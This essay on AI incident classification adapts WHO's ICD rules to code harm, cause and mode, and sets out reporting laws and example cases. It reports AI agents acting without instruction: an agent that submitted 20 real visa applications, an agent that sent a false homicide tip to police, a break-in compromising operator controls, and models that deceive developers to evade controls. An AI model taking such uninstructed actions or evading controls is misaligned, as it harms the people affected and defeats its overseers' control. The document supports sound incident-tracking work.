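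Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the exposure for their question about chatbots and self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to an estimate of the total number of American chatbot users. They used other OpenAI figures to estimate that chatbots gave undesirable responses in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

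| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records in AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with an undesirable response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Undesirable responses per 100 such conversations | 60 | 33 | 44% lower |

So the records rose sixfold while the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. The contrast is even sharper between the first and last months, when the same inputs show use growing sevenfold while the estimated weekly number of people receiving an undesirable response hardly changed. In January 2024, there were 34 million American users a week, of whom about 51,000 would have had such conversations and about 31,000 would have received an undesirable response. By December 2025, there were 243 million users a week, of whom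 about 365,000 would have had such conversations, but only about 29,000 would have received an undesirable response.

These estimates are rough because they treat every chatbot as if it behaved like ChatGPT, whose share of use was falling, and don't separate teenagers from adults. Companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, could be much worse. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their figures, they gave a 59% chance that exposure had risen while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both had risen. The remaining 32% was too uncertain to classify. They couldn't reach a conclusion about cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

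Without exposure figures, even an incident database that copied every ICD rule couldn't show whether chatbots were becoming safer. The lack of these figures isn't a fault in the categories, since the ICD doesn't include population figures either. Health departments get them from elsewhere.

### Alleged, disputed and potential harm

The harm in an AI incident may itself be in dispute, whereas people rarely dispute that someone has died, even when they disagree about the cause. A company may deny that its system was involved, a court may take years to decide, and a near harm by definition didn't injure anyone.

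WHO has detailed instructions for judging causal claims in hospital records. *Interpreting and coding causal relationships for quality and safety using ICD-11* explains the wider system these instructions belong to. If a doctor writes that a condition was "due to" or "induced by" a treatment, the coder accepts a causal link. Words such as "after", "during" and "with" establish only the timing. "Associated with" is ambiguous, so the coder should ask the doctor or look for more evidence in the file.

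A coder could apply the same test to news stories. "A teenager died after months of talking to a chatbot" gives only the timing, while "the chatbot led to the teenager's death" states a cause. But in a hospital, the claim about cause comes from a clinician who has examined the patient. In a news story, the family's lawyer may make the claim and the company's lawyer may deny it, and the coder usually has no neutral expert to ask.

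A lawsuit can describe an alleged harm in detail, and the list can have exactly the right category for it, while the facts remain in dispute. Neither of the ICD's residual categories, "other" and "unspecified", is meant for this situation. Putting the case under "unspecified" would hide what the lawsuit alleges, but if it were coded like any other case, readers couldn't tell that the facts are disputed.

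The ICD has codes for suspicions that turn out to be wrong. In one of WHO's examples, a mother finds her child playing with an empty bottle of painkillers and takes the child to hospital, where doctors establish that the child swallowed nothing. The visit gets a code for a suspected toxic effect that was ruled out, so it stays in the hospital's statistics without counting as a poisoning. An incident database could do much the same with allegations that investigators later disproved.

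### Disease records have gaps too

A defender of the analogy can reply that disease records are also incomplete and disputed. Many people die at home without having seen a doctor, so relatives' accounts may be the best evidence of the cause. Vague death certificates are common even in rich countries.

WHO's rules also turn uncertain statements into definite codes. If a certificate gives the origin of a cancer as "unknown, possibly stomach", the coder ignores "unknown" and "possibly" and records stomach cancer. If a doctor writes that cholera was due to another disease, the coder must reject that explanation, whatever the doctor's reasons. Governments still find the ICD's figures useful, even though the figures depend partly on conventions like these.

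This is a good argument against waiting for complete and undisputed records before adopting common categories in AI databases. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar point when they compare AI systems to pathogens, which also spread through populations whose exposure is hard to measure. Epidemiologists developed many of their methods because their data were poor.

The reply is less convincing about units and exposure. A death with a vague certificate still counts as one death, and the size of the country's population is usually known at least roughly. A vague report about a chatbot may cover one conversation or 100,000, and the total number of conversations is unknown. Disease surveillance during an epidemic, when many patients never get tested, is probably a better comparison than a death register.

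### What the law counts

Some AI incident records now come from companies that are legally required to report. This should reduce the dependence on news, but the companies only have to report events that fit a law's definition.

| Law | What companies must report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations | Originally due to apply from August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay in 2025 |
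| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same kind of incident as in California | Passed, and due to take effect in January 2027 |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law. Arnold and Llerena find that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, which should make the states' figures easier to combine. The EU's figures will be different because Article 73 covers many more kinds of system and harm. Anyone who uses the EU's figures will also need to check which duties applied in the period concerned, because a change in the date the duties start could look like a change in the number of incidents.

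The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of California's definition. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a state hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

Arnold and Llerena explain why the law might not apply. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They think the break-in arguably meets some of these conditions but doubt that it meets all of them. The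 increased risk of catastrophe is the hardest to show, since the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

Other authorities use different tests. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the break-in. This was presumably under a separate EU duty for general-purpose models, since Article 73 concerns high-risk systems. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents". Hoefer explains that in a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The break-in seems to fit that definition well, so it could appear in a federal count but not in California's.

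Unlike a statistical classification, a legal definition leaves some cases out on purpose. The regulator may never receive a report of an event below the threshold, and so may not record it even as "other". Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, also point out that when people download a model and run it themselves, its developer often can't see what goes wrong and so has nothing to report.

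Legislators could add "any other serious event" to the list, but companies would reasonably object that they couldn't tell what the law required. A statistician can tolerate a vague residual category because nobody gets fined for how a coder uses it. As a compromise, Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law require brief, inexpensive reports of a wider range of events, including unexpected ones, and give regulators limited powers to refine the list as they learn more. GovAI recommends including near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Either change would produce more reports of the cases for which a residual category is useful.

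### Harm, cause and mode

The part of the ICD that hospitals use to record harm from medical care resembles AI incident coding more closely than the ICD's rules for deaths do. Like an AI incident, such harm may involve a faulty product, a human mistake, or both. Southern, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *The three-part model for coding causes and mechanisms of healthcare-related adverse events*, explain how ICD-11 divides each event into harm, cause and mode. The harm is what happened to the patient, the cause is a drug, a procedure, a device or some other aspect of care, and the mode is how the cause produced the harm.

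In one of WHO's examples, a woman enters hospital to have her diabetes stabilised. A doctor mistakenly prescribes three times the usual dose of her medicine, and her blood sugar falls dangerously low.

| Part | What the coder records | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Low blood sugar in a person with diabetes | 5A21.Z |
| Cause | A drug, with an extra code for diabetes medicine | PL00&XM8S35 |
| Mode | Overdose | PL13.0 |

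The coder joins these into 5A21.Z/PL00&XM8S35/PL13.0. An analyst can then count all episodes of low blood sugar, all harm from diabetes medicines or all overdoses, without having to pick one as the main subject of the case. By contrast, someone coding the AI scribe incident had to choose among malfunction, misinformation and privacy, partly because one list mixed what went wrong with the results.

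Modes also have residual categories. When a urinary catheter leads to an infection, WHO uses "other specified" for the mode, because none of the listed modes describes how a catheter causes infection. When a patient bleeds after hip surgery and the notes contain no explanation, the mode is "unspecified". The harm and the cause keep their specific codes in both cases. Even specialists sometimes find the distinction difficult. Southern and colleagues use both examples, but in their commentary they describe the catheter case as having no documented mode, which would make it "unspecified".

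If nobody is hurt, the coder uses a different set of codes, including ones for a fall in hospital without injury, a wrong drug given without harm, and a loose orthopaedic device that causes no symptoms. Hospitals can therefore study near misses without counting them as injuries. The Hugging Face break-in harmed a company, but other escapes from test environments might fit a category for incidents without harm.

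The model applies only when the record establishes a causal link, according to *Decision algorithm for when to use the ICD-11 3-part model*. If a patient develops pneumonia on the fourth day in hospital and nobody attributes it to the treatment, the coder records the pneumonia and adds a code meaning "developed after admission". The added code records the timing without assigning blame. Many reports about chatbots and mental illness would need to be coded the same way.

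Evidence on how well coders use the model is limited. *Documentation of Drug-Related Problems with ICD-11* describes a trial in which two pharmacists coded 100 problems with medicines and initially agreed on 88%. This result is encouraging, but both pharmacists had experience with ICD-10 and had completed WHO's training for ICD-11. Southern and colleagues caution that much of the earlier testing relied on a few coders who were also helping develop the codes.

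The list of modes already includes "problem associated with clinical software", but that mode fits some AI incidents poorly. Each mode belongs to a particular class of cause, and the software mode comes under "other" causes, not under drugs. If an AI tool had recommended the triple dose of diabetes medicine, a coder who recorded a drug overdose would have no obvious place to mention the software. With the scribe's false note about psychedelic mushrooms, the difficulty is coding the harm. The patient's distress might count as a medical harm if a doctor documented it, but damage to her reputation isn't a disease or an injury.

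The model also describes one patient at a time. If the same dosing tool gave bad advice in 300 hospitals, each hospital would code its own patients, and the codes for harm, cause and mode wouldn't show that the same fault had affected them all.

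## An AI incident scheme built on the ICD's rules

The scheme below is an illustration. No organisation uses it, and its codes, identifiers and thresholds are invented. It applies WHO's rules for classifying diseases to AI incidents, to show what a database would have to decide and what would happen to cases that don't fit its categories well.

### What each record contains

| Field | Contents | Who fills it in |
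|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Each source's own words, stored separately | Reporter |
| Scope | In scope, or out of scope with a reason | Coder |
| Harm | One code, for the most serious harm | Coder |
| Cause | One code, for the kind of AI system | Coder |
| Mode | One code, for how the system led to the event | Coder |
| Identifiers | A permanent number for each finer concept | Coder |
| Cases | The number of separate acts or victims, if known | Coder |
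| Status | Alleged, disputed, confirmed or disproved | Coder |

A person reporting an incident only has to describe what happened and attach any sources. This follows WHO's rule against showing people a list of answers before they have described the event, and it keeps the form short. Long forms discourage people from reporting, and incident databases depend on their reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

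A short form doesn't make reporting legally safer. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew about it, helps people prevent the next incident but could also help someone sue the company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats anonymity for reporters as a separate design choice. Whoever designs an incident scheme has to make that choice in addition to choosing the categories.

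The separate fields for harm, cause and mode come from ICD-11's model for harm caused by medical care. They make the AI scribe incident much easier to code. The harm is a false personal record, the cause is a conversational or writing system, and the mode is false output.

The cause list has six kinds of system: conversational or writing systems, agents, image and sound generators, scoring systems, recommenders, and robots or vehicles. It groups systems by what they do, because a list based on how engineers build them would go out of date sooner. The mode list has five entries: false output, uninstructed action, failure to detect something, deliberate misuse, and hijacking by an outsider. Both lists also have "other specified" and "unspecified". Coders can combine any mode with any cause, which avoids ICD-11's difficulty with software that recommends the wrong dose of a drug.

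### Eight groups of harm

Seven of the eight groups come from a form that Perset, Aranda and Rispal drew up for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). The eighth is privacy, which would presumably fall under human rights on that form.

| Group | Specific categories |
|---|---|
| H1 Physical | Death; injury; illness |
| H2 Psychological | Suicidal crisis; dependence on a system; distress from threats or harassment |
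| H3 Reputational | False accusation; false personal record; faked image or recording |
| H4 Economic or property | Fraud; lost income; damaged property |
| H5 Environmental | Pollution; harm to wildlife; wasted water or energy |
| H6 Public services and infrastructure | Power or telecoms failure; disrupted government service; disrupted election |
| H7 Human rights | Wrongful detention; unequal treatment; wrongly refused benefit |
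| H8 Privacy | Leaked personal data; unlawful surveillance; exposure of an anonymous person |

Each group also has a code ending in Y for "other specified" and one ending in Z for "unspecified". Two more codes apply to the list as a whole. HY is for a known harm that belongs in none of the eight groups, and HZ is for a record that doesn't show which group applies. H0 is for events in which nobody was harmed. That makes 43 codes, so the MIT tracker's 1,600 incidents would average about 37 per code.

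Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a taxonomy can give every incident exactly one place without becoming too coarse to be informative. The residual categories ensure that every incident has a place, but the scheme also needs rules to ensure that it has only one. One such rule is to code the harm by its outcome and record how it came about under mode. Jiao and colleagues did much the same in the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of attachment to a chatbot. They coded loss of life as the harm and put the chatbot's misleadingly human design under failure mode. In another of their cases, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They coded the harm as a loss of rights rather than a physical harm because the student wasn't injured. In this scheme, the harm would be wrongful detention.

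The coder decides whether an event is in scope before looking at the harm codes. It is in scope if an AI system contributed to it through its output, its actions, its failure or its withdrawal. This would include pollution from a factory that an AI system controls, but not from a data centre's power supply. Agarwal and Nene (2025) make a similar distinction in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, where they object to AIAAIC listing smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre as an AI incident.

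They also doubt that a lawsuit over copyrighted training material fits the OECD's definition of an incident, but it arguably does, because the definition covers the development of AI systems and breaches of intellectual property law. Such disagreements are a good reason to keep out-of-scope records in the database, with an explanation, instead of deleting them.

### Twenty visa applications

The first case is the Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but used the real website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour as "submitting a sensitive form on a real website". The company withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so the coder needs other sources for the details. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises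 AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application in May and 19 in August, all for nonimmigrant visas and still unprocessed when reviewers found them.

The cause is an agent, and the mode is uninstructed action. The federal guidance on control incidents helps define that mode. According to Hoefer, the guidance doesn't treat an adversary's instructions, such as a prompt injection, as the primary cause of a control incident, so the scheme's notes assign those cases to "hijacking by an outsider".

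Anthropic's staff had also given the model access to the live internet, which one could call the underlying mistake. WHO would look for the earliest cause in a chain of events like this. The scheme uses the most direct cause, as Jiao and colleagues do, because news stories often don't show how the chain began.

The harm code is H0, though this is debatable. The State Department stated that its systems were never compromised, and no source describes a harm. But Anthropic described the real-world impact of all these cases as "minimal", which isn't quite "none", and somebody at the department may have spent time on the applications. If the department later reported a harm, the coder would change the code to one under public services.

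Without H0, the coder would have to record a disrupted government service that nobody reported, or leave the case out and lose a useful warning. The coder also enters 20 under "cases", so the database can count one incident and still keep the number of applications.

### A robot whose maker closed

Moxie was a talking companion robot for children that relied on remote servers. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing and warned owners that their robots would stop working. Suppose a parent reports that a seven-year-old "cried for days because her friend wouldn't wake up".

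Some databases might not accept this report. The OECD's definition covers the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, and a shutdown isn't clearly any of these. An AIID editor would ask whether much the same harm would have happened without AI. Any toy that needs a server stops working when the server is shut down, but a child probably wouldn't mourn most toys as a friend. The scheme includes the case because its scope rule covers withdrawal.

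The harm is coded H2.Y, "other specified psychological harm", because it is psychological but isn't a suicidal crisis, dependence or distress from harassment. The cause is a robot. The mode is also "other specified", because none of the five modes describes a company ending a service. The coder adds the identifier for "grief after an AI companion stops working", which might be 20417.

In a scheme without residuals, a coder would most likely choose "dependence on a system", which would group this girl with children who can't stop talking to a chatbot. A regulator who saw the category grow might require companies to make their products less absorbing, but that would do little for families whose robot had already stopped working. They might want a refund, or software that keeps the robot running.

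### A report with no outcome

Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) consists of one sentence quoted from the New York Times. It mentions the visa applications, attempts to get into other government websites, and a false tip about a homicide that an agent sent to Philadelphia police. A coder should attach the visa applications to the existing visa record and open new records for the rest.

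The cause and mode of the false tip are clear enough, since we know that an agent acted without instructions. But we can't tell from the sentence whether police investigated anyone, lost time on the tip or ignored it. The harm is therefore coded HZ, "unspecified". The coder shouldn't use H0, because the lack of any mention of harm isn't evidence that there was none.

Later reports don't settle this. EconoTimes reports that the tip went through a web portal for unsolved cases. According to Hoefer, the model sent it in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and police heard about it in early October and criticised the delay. Anthropic's judgement that the impact was minimal presumably covers the tip too, but the scheme requires someone other than the company responsible to support an H0 code. The record therefore stays at HZ until the police or another source explains what happened to the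 tip.

Reports with this little detail are common. Jiao and colleagues admitted an incident to their collection only if the report had enough detail to code a harm and a failure mode. Even so, 112 of their 1,331 incidents (8.4%) lacked the detail needed to assign a category of individual harm. They kept these incidents in the collection but left them out of the counts of individual harm. The 316 incidents involving the sexualization of a child are 24% of the collection but 26% of those with a coded individual harm. An "unspecified" row would let readers calculate either figure from the same table.

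| | Visa applications | Companion robot | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | In | In | In |
| Harm | H0, event without harm | H2.Y, other specified psychological harm | HZ, harm unspecified |
| Cause | Agent | Robot or vehicle | Agent |
| Mode | Uninstructed action | Other specified | Uninstructed action |
| Cases | 20 | 1 child | 1 |
| Status | Confirmed | Alleged | Confirmed |
| Without these codes | Counted as disruption, or dropped | Counted as dependence | Guessed, or dropped |

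### Where an awkward harm could disappear

If the database published only totals, coders could use "other" to hide harms that embarrass a company or a government. The scheme reduces this risk by requiring an identifier with every "other specified" code and publishing the number of cases for each identifier. Anyone could then see that H2.Y contained, say, 26 cases of grief over a companion. Outsiders would have less reason to examine those cases if a coder had put them under "dependence".

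H0 and "out of scope" are probably better places to hide a case, since H0 removes it from the count of harms and "out of scope" removes it from the count of incidents. A second coder should recheck a random sample of both without seeing the first coder's decision. If the reports are confidential, none of this helps outsiders much, because they can't read the original wording.

### Turning a cluster into a category

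WHO weighs five tests when it considers a new category, and none of them has a threshold. A small AI database would benefit from a numerical threshold that makes a review mandatory. The scheme assumes that a review begins when 20 incidents with the same identifier, from at least three unrelated products, have entered a residual category within two years.

The number 20 is a judgement supported by some arithmetic. If a count doubles from n to 2n, the increase is n and its typical random error is about √(3n). For a category with 20 incidents, the increase is 20 and the error is about 8. With 12 incidents, the increase would be exactly twice its random error. The higher trigger leaves a margin because AI incidents often aren't independent.

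A cluster that includes a death gets a review immediately, whatever its size, since WHO also takes severity into account.

Reaching the trigger doesn't guarantee a new category. The reviewers then apply WHO's tests in an adapted form, again with assumed limits.

| Test | Question about the cluster |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Are new incidents still arriving, or did one wave of publicity produce most of them? |
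| Distinctness | Do people who study or treat this harm think it differs from its neighbours? |
| Detail | Can two coders separate it from its neighbours using ordinary reports, with an alpha of at least 0.80? |
| Continuity | How many cases would leave each existing category? |
| Parsimony | Would the harm list stay within 60 codes? |

Suppose H2.Y has 50 incidents after two years, and 26 of them, involving four products, carry identifier 20417, for grief after an AI companion stops working. Psychologists regard this grief as different from dependence, and two coders distinguish them with an alpha of 0.84. The coders then apply both the old and new lists to the same incidents, as in bridge coding.

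| Category | Old list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a system | 40 | 34 |
| Loss of an AI companion | not on the list | 30 |
| Other specified psychological harm | 50 | 26 |
| Total | 90 | 90 |

Two of the 26 belonged in the residual after all, and six cases came from "dependence", which coders had stretched to include them. The editors would give the new category the next free code, H2.4, and publish this table with the new version of the list. Identifier 20417 wouldn't change, so a search for it would still find the original cases.

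The trigger can miss a cluster if coders describe the same harm with different identifiers. Somebody should therefore read the original wording of all the residual cases about twice a year. If a database added 300 incidents a year and a fifth went to residuals, there would be 60 records to read, which would take a day or two.

Reading like this can identify useful new categories. When Jiao and colleagues tested their codes on an initial set of incidents, they found cases that harm types written for adults couldn't describe without losing something important. They added types including sexualization, compulsive use and over-reliance.

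### Who would maintain the list

WHO has permanent committees funded by its member states, but AI incident databases have nothing similar. Someone would have to write the notes, issue identifiers, run the reviews and announce changes. If nobody did, the residual categories would keep growing and the scheme would be worse than a simpler one.

The OECD is a plausible candidate. Its expert group on AI incidents has existed since January 2023 and discussed drafts of the reporting form at four meetings in 2024, before the final version was approved that December. The group could probably handle a yearly update too, but it would need paid staff to do the coding and searching between meetings.

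One organisation can maintain the list while others receive the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes systems run by regulators from those run by agencies without regulatory powers. Both kinds could use the same list, much as hospitals and death registries both use WHO's.

### Three published proposals

In 2025, CSET, whose harm taxonomy AIID hosts, published Dixon and Frase's set of standard components for incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues list them as the type of incident, the nature and severity of harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. The components set out what information to report, but not how to code an incident that fits no category. They also cover near misses, which would help with the visa case.

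Agarwal and Nene's schema goes further, with 30 fields. Four concern the person who submits the report and are hidden from the public. Eight describe different kinds of harm, so a database can record several harms from one incident. One of these is "legal/regulatory harm", which covers any legal or regulatory consequence of the incident. If a company were fined after its chatbot leaked data, the fine would count as a harm alongside the leak, although it is a response to the leak.

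They also propose six types of incident and four causes of failure for critical digital infrastructure, such as telecoms and energy networks. Neither list has a residual category. The causes are AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and human-related AI errors. If a telecoms company lost its AI system because the supplier went bankrupt, the coder would have to choose a cause that doesn't fit or leave the cause blank.

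Perset and colleagues' form for the OECD is the closest to the illustrative scheme. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing sources and kept 29. Ten appeared in at least three sources, and the other 19 added details the ten didn't cover. Only seven are mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI system was related to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Requiring a description in the reporter's own words is a strong feature, because someone can use it to recode the incident later.

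The form's list of harms has "other (specify)" but no "unspecified". Because the form requires a type of harm, someone reporting the false police tip from Political Wire's sentence would have to guess, or type "not known" under "other". The "other" total would then mix new kinds of harm with reports that lack detail. The form also allows several types of harm per report, so the sum of the harm totals wouldn't be the number of incidents.

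| Proposal | Visa applications | Companion robot | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET components | Covered as a near miss | Described, with no fixed category | Described, with the harm left open |
| Agarwal and Nene, schema | Harm fields left blank | Psychological harm | Harm fields left blank |
| Perset and colleagues | Probably "hazard", plus a type of harm | Psychological; link to AI probably "other" | A guess, or "other" |

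In Agarwal and Nene's schema, the visa and police cases would look the same even though one has some evidence of no harm and the other has no evidence either way. The OECD's form requires a type of harm for the visa case even though no harm occurred, so analysts would have to check the severity field before counting the case.

Adding the answers "no harm" and "not known" to the OECD's form would fix most of this without making the form take longer to fill in. Perset and colleagues plan to test the form by opening the OECD's monitor to public submissions, and they allow other organisations to adapt the form. A trial could include the two answers and measure how many reports move out of "other".
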